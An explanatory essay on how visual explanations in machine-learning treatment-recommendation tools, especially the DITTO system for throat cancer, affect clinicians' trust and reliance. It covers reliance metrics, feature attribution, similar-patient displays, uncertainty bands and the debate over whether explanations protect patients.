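# Visual explanations and clinicians' trust in machine-learning treatment recommendations

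## What it means to trust a treatment recommendation the right amount

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Most research on machine-learning systems for this purpose concerns diagnosis or risk prediction. Some newer systems recommend a treatment, and some of these include charts meant to show why the model recommends one option, how certain the recommendation is, and when the clinician should disregard it. Patients need clinicians to follow good advice and reject bad advice. This is a narrower goal than building trust, which designers often describe as the purpose of such charts.

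An oncologist planning radiation for a patient with cancer of the oropharynx, the part of the throat behind the mouth, may have to decide whether to add chemotherapy, which may improve control of the tumor but can damage the blood, nerves or gut. *DITTO* (Wentzel, Attia and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for such decisions. Its screen shows a recommendation as a percentage, five-year survival curves with and without chemotherapy, a band of uncertainty around the curves, a chart of how far each patient characteristic shifted the recommendation, and similar past patients with their outcomes. If the recommendation is 80% in favor of chemotherapy and the oncologist had meant to leave it out, she has to decide whether the recommendation reflects something she missed or is a mistake for this patient.

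### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is an attitude, the clinician's belief that she can depend on the model's advice, while reliance is the behavior of acting on that advice, whether or not she says she trusts it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that either can occur without the other. A person may trust a system highly merely because it agrees with her, and may have to use a system she distrusts.

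Trust still matters because, as Lee and See (2004) argued in *Trust in Automation*, it guides reliance when a machine is too complex to understand fully in practice, as it often is for an oncologist using a neural network. But trust and reliance are only loosely linked. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers to a questionnaire about relying on the system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), which leaves more than 80% of the variation in their behavior unexplained. A questionnaire alone can even mislead researchers about which advice clinicians are more likely to accept. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians gave some versions of the AI advice lower trust ratings than the Centor score, a familiar clinical rule for judging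 a sore throat, yet they were more likely to agree with the AI.

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Lee and See used the older terms "misuse" and "disuse" for similar failures, and cautioned that reliance is often a matter of degree. This applies to medicine, where an oncologist can accept a recommendation for chemotherapy but change the drug or the dose.

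Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance. Under the standard definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* takes from Mosier and colleagues, a person with automation bias uses automated cues as a shortcut instead of actively looking for information. This leads to commission errors, in which the person acts on bad advice, and omission errors, in which she misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. Automation bias is a habit of mind, so the term is narrower than over-reliance. An oncologist who checks the scans and the pathology report, thinks hard and still follows a wrong recommendation has over-relied without showing automation bias.

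The effect can be large. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants prescribed with the help of software alerts, some of which were deliberately wrong. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give an alert it should have given, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people working without software. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a diagnostic system in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for the computer's wrong one in 6% of cases. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and when their shift is nearly over.

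Healthy skepticism is the readiness to check a recommendation and to disregard it only when there is a reason. A senior oncologist who ignores the model on every patient is under-relying on it, because she ignores it even when it is right. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which experienced clinicians often dismissed AI advice regardless of its quality, while novices relied too heavily on advice that was wrong.

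Clinicians should trust a model in line with how reliable it is, both in general and for the patient at hand. Researchers call this goal trust calibration. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* endorses the view, from a review by Asan and colleagues, that clinicians' trust should be appropriate rather than as high as possible. A chart that raises trust in all of a model's recommendations will lead clinicians to accept more wrong advice as well as more right advice. Whether patients benefit then depends on how often the model is right and how bad its mistakes are.

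The second half of that aim seems much harder. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, reports signs that trust is roughly sensible across groups of clinicians, since more experienced clinicians, who have less to gain from the help, trust the systems less. But in individual cases, clinicians often could not reliably tell a correct recommendation from an incorrect one, and their performance dropped substantially when the advice was wrong. The oncologist may know that a model is right for 85% of patients and still have little idea whether it is wrong for this one.

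### Why treatment is harder than diagnosis

All these definitions require someone to judge which advice was right. This is often possible for a diagnosis. A biopsy shows whether the lump was cancer, or a panel of radiologists labels the image, and the researcher compares the model's answer with the result.

A treatment recommendation is hard to check because nobody can observe the outcome of the option the patient did not receive. If a patient has chemotherapy and is alive five years later, nobody knows what would have happened with radiation alone. A death does not prove the advice wrong either, because patients can do badly after the best available decision. A model therefore has to estimate a treatment's effect from what happened to other patients. These estimates can be biased because doctors chose who got chemotherapy, and they may have given it mostly to patients whose cancer already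 looked more dangerous. Comparing outcomes without accounting for this difference would then make chemotherapy look harmful.

Experts also disagree about treatment, sometimes because good evidence does not exist. Sivaraman and colleagues stress that treatment decisions come in sequence. Researchers usually picture diagnostic support as a single decision with a few possible answers, whereas a clinician who prescribes a treatment can watch the response and change course at the next visit. In throat cancer, chemotherapy can come before radiation or alongside it, and surgery on the neck may follow. Whether it was wise to hold back chemotherapy at the start depends partly on what the team does later, so scoring one step on its own can mislead.

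Researchers who want to count "wrong advice" in a treatment study need an outside standard to judge it against. They can ask a panel of experts what it would have done. This is practical, but it measures agreement with the panel, so a model that found something the experts overlooked would be counted as wrong. A clinical guideline is more stable and more public, but guidelines handle individual variation poorly, which is a large part of the reason for building a personalized model.

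The remaining option is to plant the error. The researcher writes a vignette, a patient case on paper, and attaches plainly unsuitable advice, such as a drug the patient cannot safely take. This leaves little doubt about what the clinician should do, but the result may not fully apply to real models, whose errors may be harder to spot. Any rate of over-reliance on treatment advice has to be interpreted alongside the standard used to judge that advice.

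### How researchers measure trust and reliance

The simplest measure is a trust rating, in which participants say on a numbered scale how much they trust the system or a given piece of advice. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) asked 68 health professionals, 59 of them nurses, to judge a series of vignettes, and recorded both a three-item trust score and the decision to accept or reject the advice. Recording both is good practice because the rating alone measures only attitude.

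Agreement with the model is the share of final decisions that match its recommendation. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the model's recommendation. Both measure reliance, and neither depends on whether the model was right. That makes them attractive for treatment studies, which may have no accepted right answer, but a rise in agreement could reflect either better or worse decisions.

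Where the decision is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice. Write $x_0$ for the person's first estimate, $a$ for the model's advice and $x_1$ for the final estimate:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{x_1 - x_0}{a - x_0}$$

The result is the fraction of the gap between the person's first estimate and the advice that she closes. It is 0 if she keeps her estimate and 1 if she adopts the model's. Suppose an oncologist first puts a patient's chance of surviving five years at 60%, the model computes 80%, and she settles on 70%. She has moved 10 of a possible 20 points, so the weight is 0.5.

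The weight of advice tells us more than how close the final answer is to the model's because, as *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains, a final answer can be close to the advice either because the person moved toward it or because she started there. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the ratio becomes unstable when the advice is very near the first estimate, because the denominator is tiny. The ratio also requires numerical answers, so it can't be used for a plain choice for or against chemotherapy. *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023) used a suitable task, in which 32 physicians estimated the survival probability of critically ill patients before seeing a computed one. Like agreement, the weight of advice doesn't measure whether the advice was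 good enough to justify relying on it that much.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures in 2023 that does take account of it. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, set out the logic clearly. The participant decides alone, sees the advice, and decides again. Cases in which her first decision already matched the advice drop out, because nobody can tell whether she relied on the model or simply thought the same. The rest divide according to who was right at the start:

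$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where she starts wrong, the model is right, and she switches to the right answer}}{\text{all cases where she starts wrong and the model is right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where she starts right, the model is wrong, and she holds firm}}{\text{all cases where she starts right and the model is wrong}}$$

A perfect decision-maker scores 1 on both. The two scores need to be read together, as an experiment by von Felten and colleagues illustrates. Forty-six lay participants sorted invented patients into common cold, influenza and dengue fever, with advice from two models. One was trained on balanced data and the other on data in which dengue was far too common. With the model trained on unbalanced data, average relative self-reliance was higher (0.75 against 0.58), but relative AI reliance was much lower (0.12 against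 0.55). Participants were mostly ignoring that model, including when it was right, so their higher self-reliance was not an improvement.

Both measures require a record of what the person decided before seeing the recommendation, and 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis collected one. In a clinic, the oncologist may see the recommendation before making any decision, so these scores might not describe what happens there. The review also found that 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, so their results may not apply to oncologists.

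### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a clinician chooses for or against chemotherapy in a long series of vignettes, each with an agreed right answer. Her first choice differs from the model's in 50 vignettes, and the model is right in 30 of these and she is right in 20. In one version of the example, she sees only the model's recommendation. In the other, she makes the same first choices but also sees an explanation.

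| | Recommendation only | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Starts wrong, model right (30 cases): switches | 21 | 24 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Starts right, model wrong (20 cases): holds firm | 12 | 9 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Final choice agrees with the model (of 50) | 29 | 35 |
| Final choice is correct (of 50) | 33 | 33 |

The explanation encourages clinicians to use the system, and agreement rises from 58% to 70%. But no more patients get the right treatment, because the explanation changed three decisions from wrong to right and three from right to wrong. A study that measured only agreement would not show that the number of correct decisions stayed the same.

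The tie depends on how many of the disagreements the model gets right. If the four rates stay the same and the model is right in 40 of the 50 disagreements, the explanation raises the number of correct decisions from 34 to an average of 36.5. If the model is right in only 20, the explanation lowers the number from 32 to 29.5. Experimenters often set this proportion themselves. For example, von Felten and colleagues showed participants equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, although their two models were right about 82% and 73% of the time on test data. This is a reasonable way to collect enough errors to study, but it makes overall accuracy in the experiment a poor guide to accuracy in practice. The two rates are a better guide if people behave the same way when errors are rarer, but the findings on complacency suggest that they may not.

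Real experiments have produced patterns like the invented one. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included example cases, which resemble the similar-patient chart, led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone. They also led to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation, by somewhere between 1.0% and 24.6%. These results point in the same direction as the table, though the match is not exact because the comparison groups differ. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. This is weak evidence of better judgment, because the explanations' effect on following the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and participants overrode wrong advice about as often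 with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%).

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to defining appropriate reliance by whether the advice turned out to be correct. In their view, this confuses how much a person relies on the model with how well she can tell when to rely on it. They define the level of reliance as the probability of choosing the model's recommendation when it differs from one's own, and they separately measure the loss from relying too much or too little and the loss from relying on the model in the wrong cases.

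The invented clinician shows why the separation is useful. Following the model in 29 of the 50 disagreements, chosen at random, would produce 25.8 correct decisions on average, and following it in 35 would produce 27. The clinician's choices about when to follow the model therefore added 7.2 correct decisions before the explanation and 6 after it. The explanation made her rely more on a model that was right more often than she was in these disagreements, but it also made her slightly worse at catching the model's mistakes.

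Guo and colleagues also want errors weighted by the harm they cause, since a simple count treats a mistake in a nearly even decision the same as a serious one. This is a serious objection for treatment decisions. If the evidence for and against chemotherapy is almost even, following the model in error does the patient little expected harm. A simple count also treats giving a patient needless chemotherapy as equal to failing to give chemotherapy that the patient needed, and few oncologists or patients would consider those errors equally bad.

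## What the displays compute and what they can reveal about an error

What the software calculates before drawing a chart partly determines whether the chart helps a clinician catch a model's mistakes. An attentive oncologist could notice some errors from the chart, but others leave it looking as it would if the recommendation were sound.

If a model trained to imitate physicians displays 62% for chemotherapy, it estimates a 62% chance that the physicians in its training records would have given this patient chemotherapy. A model trained to optimize outcomes favors whichever option did better in simulation. DITTO, the throat-cancer system of Wentzel and colleagues, offers both kinds of model. Neither model's percentage is the chance that chemotherapy will work. A chart explaining an imitation model can show why doctors tended to choose a treatment, but not whether they were right.

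### Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides the model's output among the patient's characteristics. Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, reviewed 43 papers on clinical interfaces and found that many of the interfaces show each attribution with the patient's actual value for that characteristic. Every such chart needs a baseline, or reference patient, and its bars account for the difference between the model's outputs for the real patient and the reference patient.

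Shapley values, a method borrowed from economics, are one way to compute the bars. The method turns the reference patient into the real patient one characteristic at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. The size of each change depends on the order of the steps, so the method averages each characteristic's change over every possible order. Ten characteristics can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so software usually uses a sample of the orders.

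Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a cheaper method called integrated gradients. It changes all the characteristics together, moving in a straight line from the baseline to the patient. At each point on the line, the software measures the slope for each characteristic, meaning how fast the output would change if that characteristic alone changed slightly. The attribution is the average slope multiplied by the distance the characteristic has moved:

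$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model's output, $x$ is the patient, $x'$ is the baseline and $x_i$ is the characteristic in question. In practice, the software adds up the slopes at 20 to 300 points.

Both methods have a property called completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the two outputs:

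$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Completeness makes a waterfall chart possible. The chart begins at the baseline output, each bar starts where the previous one ended, and the last bar ends at the model's output for the patient. In an invented example, the model's output for the reference patient is 40%. Affected lymph nodes add 20 percentage points, tumor size adds 12, age subtracts 7, and all other features together subtract 3, so the chart ends at 62%.

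Suppose that chemotherapy would harm this patient and a better model would have returned 20%. The bars would still run from 40% to 62%, because completeness guarantees that the chart accounts for the model's whole output, whether or not that output is right. Completeness follows from calculus and holds for practically any network, including one with random weights.

The bars also change with the baseline. Suppose the patient is 67 and the model's support for chemotherapy falls with age. Reference patient A is 58, with a small tumor and no affected nodes. Reference patient B is 75, with a fairly large tumor and some affected nodes.

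| | Compared with A | Compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| Output for the reference patient | 40% | 50% |
| Affected lymph nodes | +20 | +8 |
| Tumor size | +12 | +2 |
| Age | −7 | +5 |
| Other | −3 | −3 |
| Output for this patient | 62% | 62% |

Age counts against chemotherapy in one chart and in favor of it in the other, although the patient and the model are the same. Both charts are correct, but they compare the patient with different baselines. A designer can also use an average over many patients as the baseline, and the bars then add up to the model's output minus its average prediction for those patients (*Integrated Gradient Correlation*, 2024). An oncologist who doesn't know which baseline the designer chose can't properly interpret a bar.

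Even with the same baseline, the methods can disagree. For example, if a model outputs the smaller of two scores, and the scores go from a baseline of 0 each to a patient's values of 1 and 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first score, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the patient, so only its changes move the output. Shapley values split the credit equally, because whichever score changes second produces the whole rise. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. Other routes from the baseline to the patient give further sets of bars, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that all of them satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues had argued that the straight line was special, but *Four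 Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness.

Both methods also run the model on patients who don't exist. Sundararajan and colleagues criticize Shapley values for this, because combining baseline values with a patient's values may produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. Integrated gradients has a similar problem, since a point halfway between two tumor sites doesn't represent any actual site.

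Attribution is best at exposing errors in which the model depends on something it shouldn't. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* shows a brain scan that a model correctly classified as containing a tumor, but the explanation highlighted the eyeball. A physician who saw that would rightly doubt the model's next answer. An attribution chart can also expose a data-entry mistake. If the largest bar is for lymph nodes but the scan shows none affected, someone entered the wrong value.

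Attribution is much less useful for revealing an error that looks medically plausible. If the model gives nodal spread twice the weight it should, the chart shows a long bar for nodal spread, which most oncologists would expect to see. A bar chart also omits any information the model never received, such as a kidney problem recorded only in the doctor's notes. It does not show interactions separately either, for example if nodal spread should favor chemotherapy only in patients fit enough to tolerate it. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions.

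Clinicians may also think the bars show causes. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that such explanations rest on correlations, which can be spurious, while a clinician may assume that they describe how the disease works. The bar for tumor size describes how the model uses tumor size, so it doesn't mean that shrinking the tumor would make chemotherapy less useful.

The attribution method can also be at fault. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that reliably separated a model's errors from those of the attribution method. Harvard Catalyst describes a comparison on chest X-rays in which heat maps, which display attribution over the image, were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease. The researchers suspected that coarse resolution was partly responsible, since according to The Decoder the software stretched maps of 14 by 14 pixels over images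 of about 2000 by 2000. A table of patient characteristics doesn't have this resolution problem, but its explanation still needs to be tested separately from the model.

### Similar patients

A similar-patient display shows past patients who resemble the current one, with their treatments and outcomes. The software uses a method called nearest neighbors, which describes each patient as a list of numbers and selects the past patients whose lists are closest to the current patient's. If 80% of the neighbors who had chemotherapy and 60% of those who didn't survived five years, a reader could easily conclude that chemotherapy raises five-year survival by 20 percentage points.

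That conclusion is safe only if the treated and untreated neighbors were alike to begin with. One partial remedy is to match patients on their propensity score, the estimated probability that a patient with these characteristics would receive the treatment. The software keeps only those neighbors whose score lies within a set tolerance of the new patient's. Wentzel and colleagues define the tolerance as a fraction $\alpha$ of the spread of the scores, measured as log-odds:

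$$\text{tolerance} = \alpha \times \text{standard deviation of } \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 1.5, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the new patient's probability of chemotherapy is 60%. The software then accepts patients whose probability was between about 56% and 64%. If too few qualify, it has to widen the tolerance, which DITTO does in steps until it has at least five treated and five untreated patients. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the range would be 41% to 76%, and the matched patients would no longer be very alike. In a group of five, one death changes the survival rate by 20 percentage points.

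Matching can balance only what the records contain, so if doctors withheld chemotherapy from frail patients and nobody recorded frailty, the comparison stays biased. The row-by-row display is better here than a single average because an oncologist may notice that the treated patients had more advanced tumors and discount the comparison. Several of the health professionals Sheng and colleagues interviewed warned that a badly chosen comparison group can itself introduce bias.

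DITTO judges how similar patients are by their distance in the model's embedding, the list of numbers the network computes for each patient on the way to its recommendation. If the network gives almost no weight to smoking, it places smokers and non-smokers close together, and the display repeats this mistake by showing a heavy smoker's neighbors, who may never have smoked, as similar patients. DITTO's training procedure also pulls together patients who received the same sequence of treatments. If the display reports that all the similar patients had chemotherapy, that is therefore partly a result of how the network arranges patients, and the oncologist shouldn't count it as an independent second opinion.

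But the outcomes of those similar patients are real, so they can contradict the model. Wentzel and colleagues describe a case in which the model predicted 89% survival with high confidence, but only 40% of the similar patients had lived two years. Such a disagreement gives an oncologist good reason to look more closely, though she can conclude little from agreement. The interview studies cover how clinicians react when explanations conflict.

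### Uncertainty intervals

Designers usually draw uncertainty as a shaded band around a survival curve or as a range beside a number. One way to compute it is with dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units during training so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on a few of them. If the software leaves dropout on afterward and runs the same patient's data through the network repeatedly, the prediction varies slightly each time, and the range that covers 95% of the predictions becomes the 95% interval. DITTO runs each prediction at least 20 times. With exactly 20 runs, the ends of the interval depend almost entirely on the highest and lowest results.

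A wide interval can warn the clinician that the prediction is fragile, but a narrow one shows only that thinned versions of one network, all trained on the same records, give similar predictions. If those records overstate survival because the hospital lost track of its sickest patients, every run will overstate it too, and the interval can be narrow but too high. The 89% prediction may have been too high for this reason, although the similar patients could have been misleading instead.

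The interval also does not show whether a particular patient will survive. A model may be right that 62 of every 100 such patients survive five years, with a very narrow interval around the 62, and still nobody can say whether this patient will be one of them. Comparing the predictions with outcomes in a large number of new patients is a better test of whether the percentages are right, but the result describes the model as a whole. Experimenters have tried to reduce over-reliance by showing uncertainty, and their results are discussed with the other tests of interface changes.

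### Unusual-patient warnings

A model may fail on patients unlike those it learned from, so some systems measure how unusual the current patient is. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average past patient, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each characteristic varies and which ones tend to vary together. The distance can therefore be large even when each value is ordinary, if the combination is unusual. Suppose tumor size and nodal spread have a correlation of 0.8. A patient who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 1.6. For a patient with an equally large tumor but nodal spread 1.5 standard deviations below average, the distance is 4.7, because large tumors with so little spread are rare in this cohort.

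Most clinicians would find the raw distance meaningless, so the software may convert it into a percentile or a simple symbol. DITTO shows a thumbs-down when the patient is farther out than 75% of the cohort. A cutoff like this would flag about a quarter of the cohort whether the model was good or bad, and no one has found that predictions begin to fail there.

The warning can give false alarms and miss bad recommendations. An unusual patient, such as one with an exceptionally small tumor, may be easy to treat. A typical patient may get bad advice if the model is biased against a treatment in general, and the display will still show a reassuring symbol. The calculation also uses only the model's inputs. A patient with one kidney is a poor candidate for some chemotherapy drugs, but can look typical if kidney function isn't among those inputs.

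### What-if changes and ranked treatments

A what-if display lets the clinician change an input and run the model again. A related chart, the partial dependence plot, shows the model's output as a curve while one characteristic varies and the others stay fixed. Sheng and colleagues describe a version with a bar chart below the curve showing the number of past patients, so a clinician can see where the curve is based on very few patients.

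These displays make it easy to spot implausible behavior that needs investigating, such as predicted survival rising as the tumor grows or the recommendation flipping when only the patient's race changes. They can also correct the mistaken belief that the length of an attribution bar predicts what happens when the characteristic changes. In the example with two scores, integrated gradients gave the second score no credit, even though setting it to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Shapley values gave it half the credit, even though lowering it from 3 to 2 would not change the output.

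The software can also predict survival with and without chemotherapy, but the difference is only as reliable as the model's estimate of the treatment effect, which is subject to confounding in the patient records. Changing one characteristic alone can produce a patient who could not exist, and the model will still return a number that looks reliable.

A ranked list of treatments shows what the model would recommend if the clinician rejected its first choice, and how close the options' scores were. The order depends on how the designers weigh one outcome against another. Suppose option A gives 78% five-year survival and a 30% risk of needing a feeding tube, while option B gives 75% and 12%. If each point of feeding-tube risk subtracts a tenth of a point from the survival figure, A scores 75 and B scores 73.8. If it subtracts three tenths, A scores 69 and B ranks first with 71.4. Even if every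 prediction is accurate, the ranking can be wrong for a patient who dreads a feeding tube. The oncologist and the patient can notice this if the display shows the outcomes separately, but not if it shows only a single score. Options that the designers left out don't appear in the list.

### The case for and against explanation as a safeguard

Several critics doubt that displays like these can protect an individual patient. They mainly criticize post hoc explanation, in which a second calculation accounts for the output of a model too complex to read directly. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* holds that current methods can't give a clinician the reasons behind a prediction for one patient. It draws on Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), who argued that explanations of single predictions can't assure a clinician that the prediction is right. The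 waterfall chart supports this argument, since its bars add up equally well for a good recommendation and a bad one. Babic and colleagues, quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, call the result "ersatz understanding", meaning that the user wrongly believes she understands the model better.

On this view, assurance has to come from testing. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* points out that doctors prescribed aspirin and statins without knowing how they worked, and that trials justified their use. This is a strong argument about whether a hospital should adopt a model, but it is less useful to an oncologist who already uses one and suspects that it is wrong about a particular patient.

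In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check the answer. Suppose a model classifies a maze as solvable. Without an explanation, the user has to trust that answer or solve the maze herself. If the model also draws a route, she can quickly trace it and reject it if it crosses a wall. She can do this whether or not the drawing reflects how the model found its answer.

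They support the theory with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments, checking whether person and model together did better than either alone. In five results the explanation let the user verify the answer, and all five showed this gain. Of the other 24, where the explanation didn't allow verification, 21 showed no such gain, including the only one about medical treatment, the sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues. The remaining three showed it, but so did a recommendation with a confidence score and no explanation.

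The pattern is striking but not conclusive. Fok and Weld classified published studies themselves, and all five successes involved mazes or questions with definite answers, so the type of task might explain the gains. Their standard is also demanding, because a display that helped an oncologist catch some errors would count as a failure if she was still slightly less accurate than the model alone.

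Their account of why explanations fail applies well to treatment recommendations. If a model is wrong for a plausible reason, like the one that gave nodal spread too much weight, the explanation raises no suspicion. A model can also be right for a bad reason, like the one that used the eyeball, and a clinician who notices may reject a correct answer. Even if she doesn't reject it, she still has to work out the decision herself.

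No display can let an oncologist verify a treatment recommendation the way a drawn route lets her verify a path through a maze, because nobody will observe what the other option would have done. She can still check the information behind the recommendation, such as whether the scan shows three affected nodes, whether the patients presented as similar really were, and whether the model's data included the missing kidney. Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree, which allows for this partial help. They also conjecture that if the question were which of three exits is nearest, a route to the recommended exit wouldn't help much but routes to all three would. This favors showing the predicted results of every treatment over defending one, though an oncologist can't check a survival curve by tracing it, as she could a path.

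Like Guo and colleagues, Fok and Weld object to grading reliance by whether the advice turned out to be correct. They prefer to call reliance appropriate when a person follows the model in cases where she should expect it to do better than she would. A warning that a patient is unusual makes more sense by this standard, because it can give the oncologist a reason to expect the model to do worse for that patient, even though it can't verify the model's answer.

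Others, such as Kundu (2021) in *AI in medicine must be explainable*, hold that explanation is necessary. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) sets out arguments from 34 publications on both sides and finds no consensus or trend toward one.

The defenders' best-known example is a model that wrongly learned that asthma made pneumonia less dangerous, because hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients to intensive care and saving them. An explanation that listed asthma as protective would alarm most physicians. The philosopher Alex London replies that the model was accurate about patients who received standard care, and that data on their treatment would have fixed the problem. I find this reply weak for a system that recommends treatment, because such a model might lead clinicians to withhold the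 care that kept those patients safe.

 The example mostly supports explanation as a tool for developers, though, since they could find such an error before any clinician used the system.

Defenders also argue that explanations help when a physician disagrees with the model, because an unexplained output gives her no reasons to weigh against her own. Opponents answer that she still has the rest of the clinical picture and the model's track record. An explanation can sometimes resolve the disagreement by showing her an affected node that she had missed. But if she wants to know whether the model used kidney function, a list of its inputs is enough.

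Critics of the comparison with drugs point out that a drug's trial results usually carry over to other hospitals, while a model can fail in the next one. Blackman and Veerapen cite an eye-screening model that surpassed specialists during training but couldn't grade many images from a poorly lit hospital in Thailand. They reply that clinicians can learn about such risks if developers openly report how they trained and tested the model. That seems right, and it favors local testing over a chart for each patient.

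Another argument is that if clinicians are responsible for a decision and patients must consent to it, both seem entitled to reasons for it. Blackman and Veerapen compare an unexplained model to clinical guidelines. About half of the recommendations in those guidelines rest on expert opinion alone, but clinicians still use the guidelines as one consideration among several. Blackman and Veerapen conclude that the arguments rule out unexplained systems that act on their own, but not those that advise a clinician.

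They add that requiring explainability can't improve the best achievable performance, because it only narrows the choice of models. This is true of the best possible model, but it applies less to the model a team will find with data from only a few hundred patients. In that case, a simpler, more readable model may well hold up better in a new hospital.

Between these positions, *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (2022) asks for explanations that are sufficient for the clinical situation rather than exhaustive. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* reviews some authors who would demand more explanation as the stakes rise and others who would accept less where patients have no good alternative. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes that an explanation is useful when it helps people decide whether to accept, question or disregard a recommendation.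 It calls for studies that compare a prediction alone, a prediction with an explanation, and a prediction with both an explanation and a display of uncertainty. These studies would also examine safety when the clinician and the model disagree.

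## A design study with oncologists: the DITTO system for head and neck cancer

DITTO simulates a patient, creating what researchers call a digital twin, so that an oncologist can compare treatments before choosing one. Wentzel and colleagues designed it with radiation oncologists at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston to encourage skepticism as well as trust. They also published measurements of how well its models predict, so readers can check whether an oncologist would have good reason to rely on the charts.

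Treatment for head and neck cancer is hard to choose partly because survival is high, at around 86% for many patients. Much current research therefore aims to spare them side effects. Chemotherapy before radiation may shrink the tumor and so prevent severe long-term harm, but it may also raise the risk of death.

DITTO reduces treatment to three yes-or-no decisions: whether to give chemotherapy before radiation (induction chemotherapy), whether to give it during radiation (concurrent chemotherapy), and whether to remove lymph nodes from the neck (neck dissection). Real treatment can involve several rounds of each, with varying doses. The most senior clinician to comment on the simplification said it matched the critical points in standard care and called it "a great start".

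### The earlier digital twin

DITTO's models grew out of earlier work by the same group. Tardini, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Treatment Selection in Sequential Systemic and Locoregional Therapy*, built a pair of simulations, one standing in for the patient and one for the physician. They trained the simulated physician with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates a value, $Q$, for each option. This is the reward to expect if the physician picks that option now and makes the best choices afterward. Training therefore starts with the last decision and works backward:

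$$Q_3(s_3,a_3)=\mathbb{E}\left[R \mid s_3,a_3\right]$$

$$Q_2(s_2,a_2)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a_3} Q_3(s_3,a_3)\,\middle|\, s_2,a_2\right]$$

Here $s$ is the patient's history up to that decision, including the response to earlier treatment, $a$ is the physician's choice, and $R$ is the final reward. $Q_1$ follows from $Q_2$ in the same way. A model trained this way can favor induction chemotherapy because a good response might let the team skip later chemotherapy. A model that scored each decision separately would not account for that advantage.

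To calculate a reward, the researchers had to put survival and side effects on one scale. Their combined formula was:

$$R = \text{alive at four years} - (\text{feeding tube} + \text{aspiration after treatment} - \text{aspiration before})$$

Each term is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and aspiration means that food or liquid gets into the lungs. A patient who is alive at four years, with no feeding tube six months after treatment and no new aspiration, scores 1. A survivor who needed the tube but had no new aspiration scores 0, the same as a patient who died with neither problem. A survivor with both problems scores −1, lower than the patient who died. Few patients would agree with that ranking, and a feeding tube at six months may not be permanent. The team also trained a version on survival alone, but under this formula, what counts as "optimal" depends heavily on the weights the designers chose.

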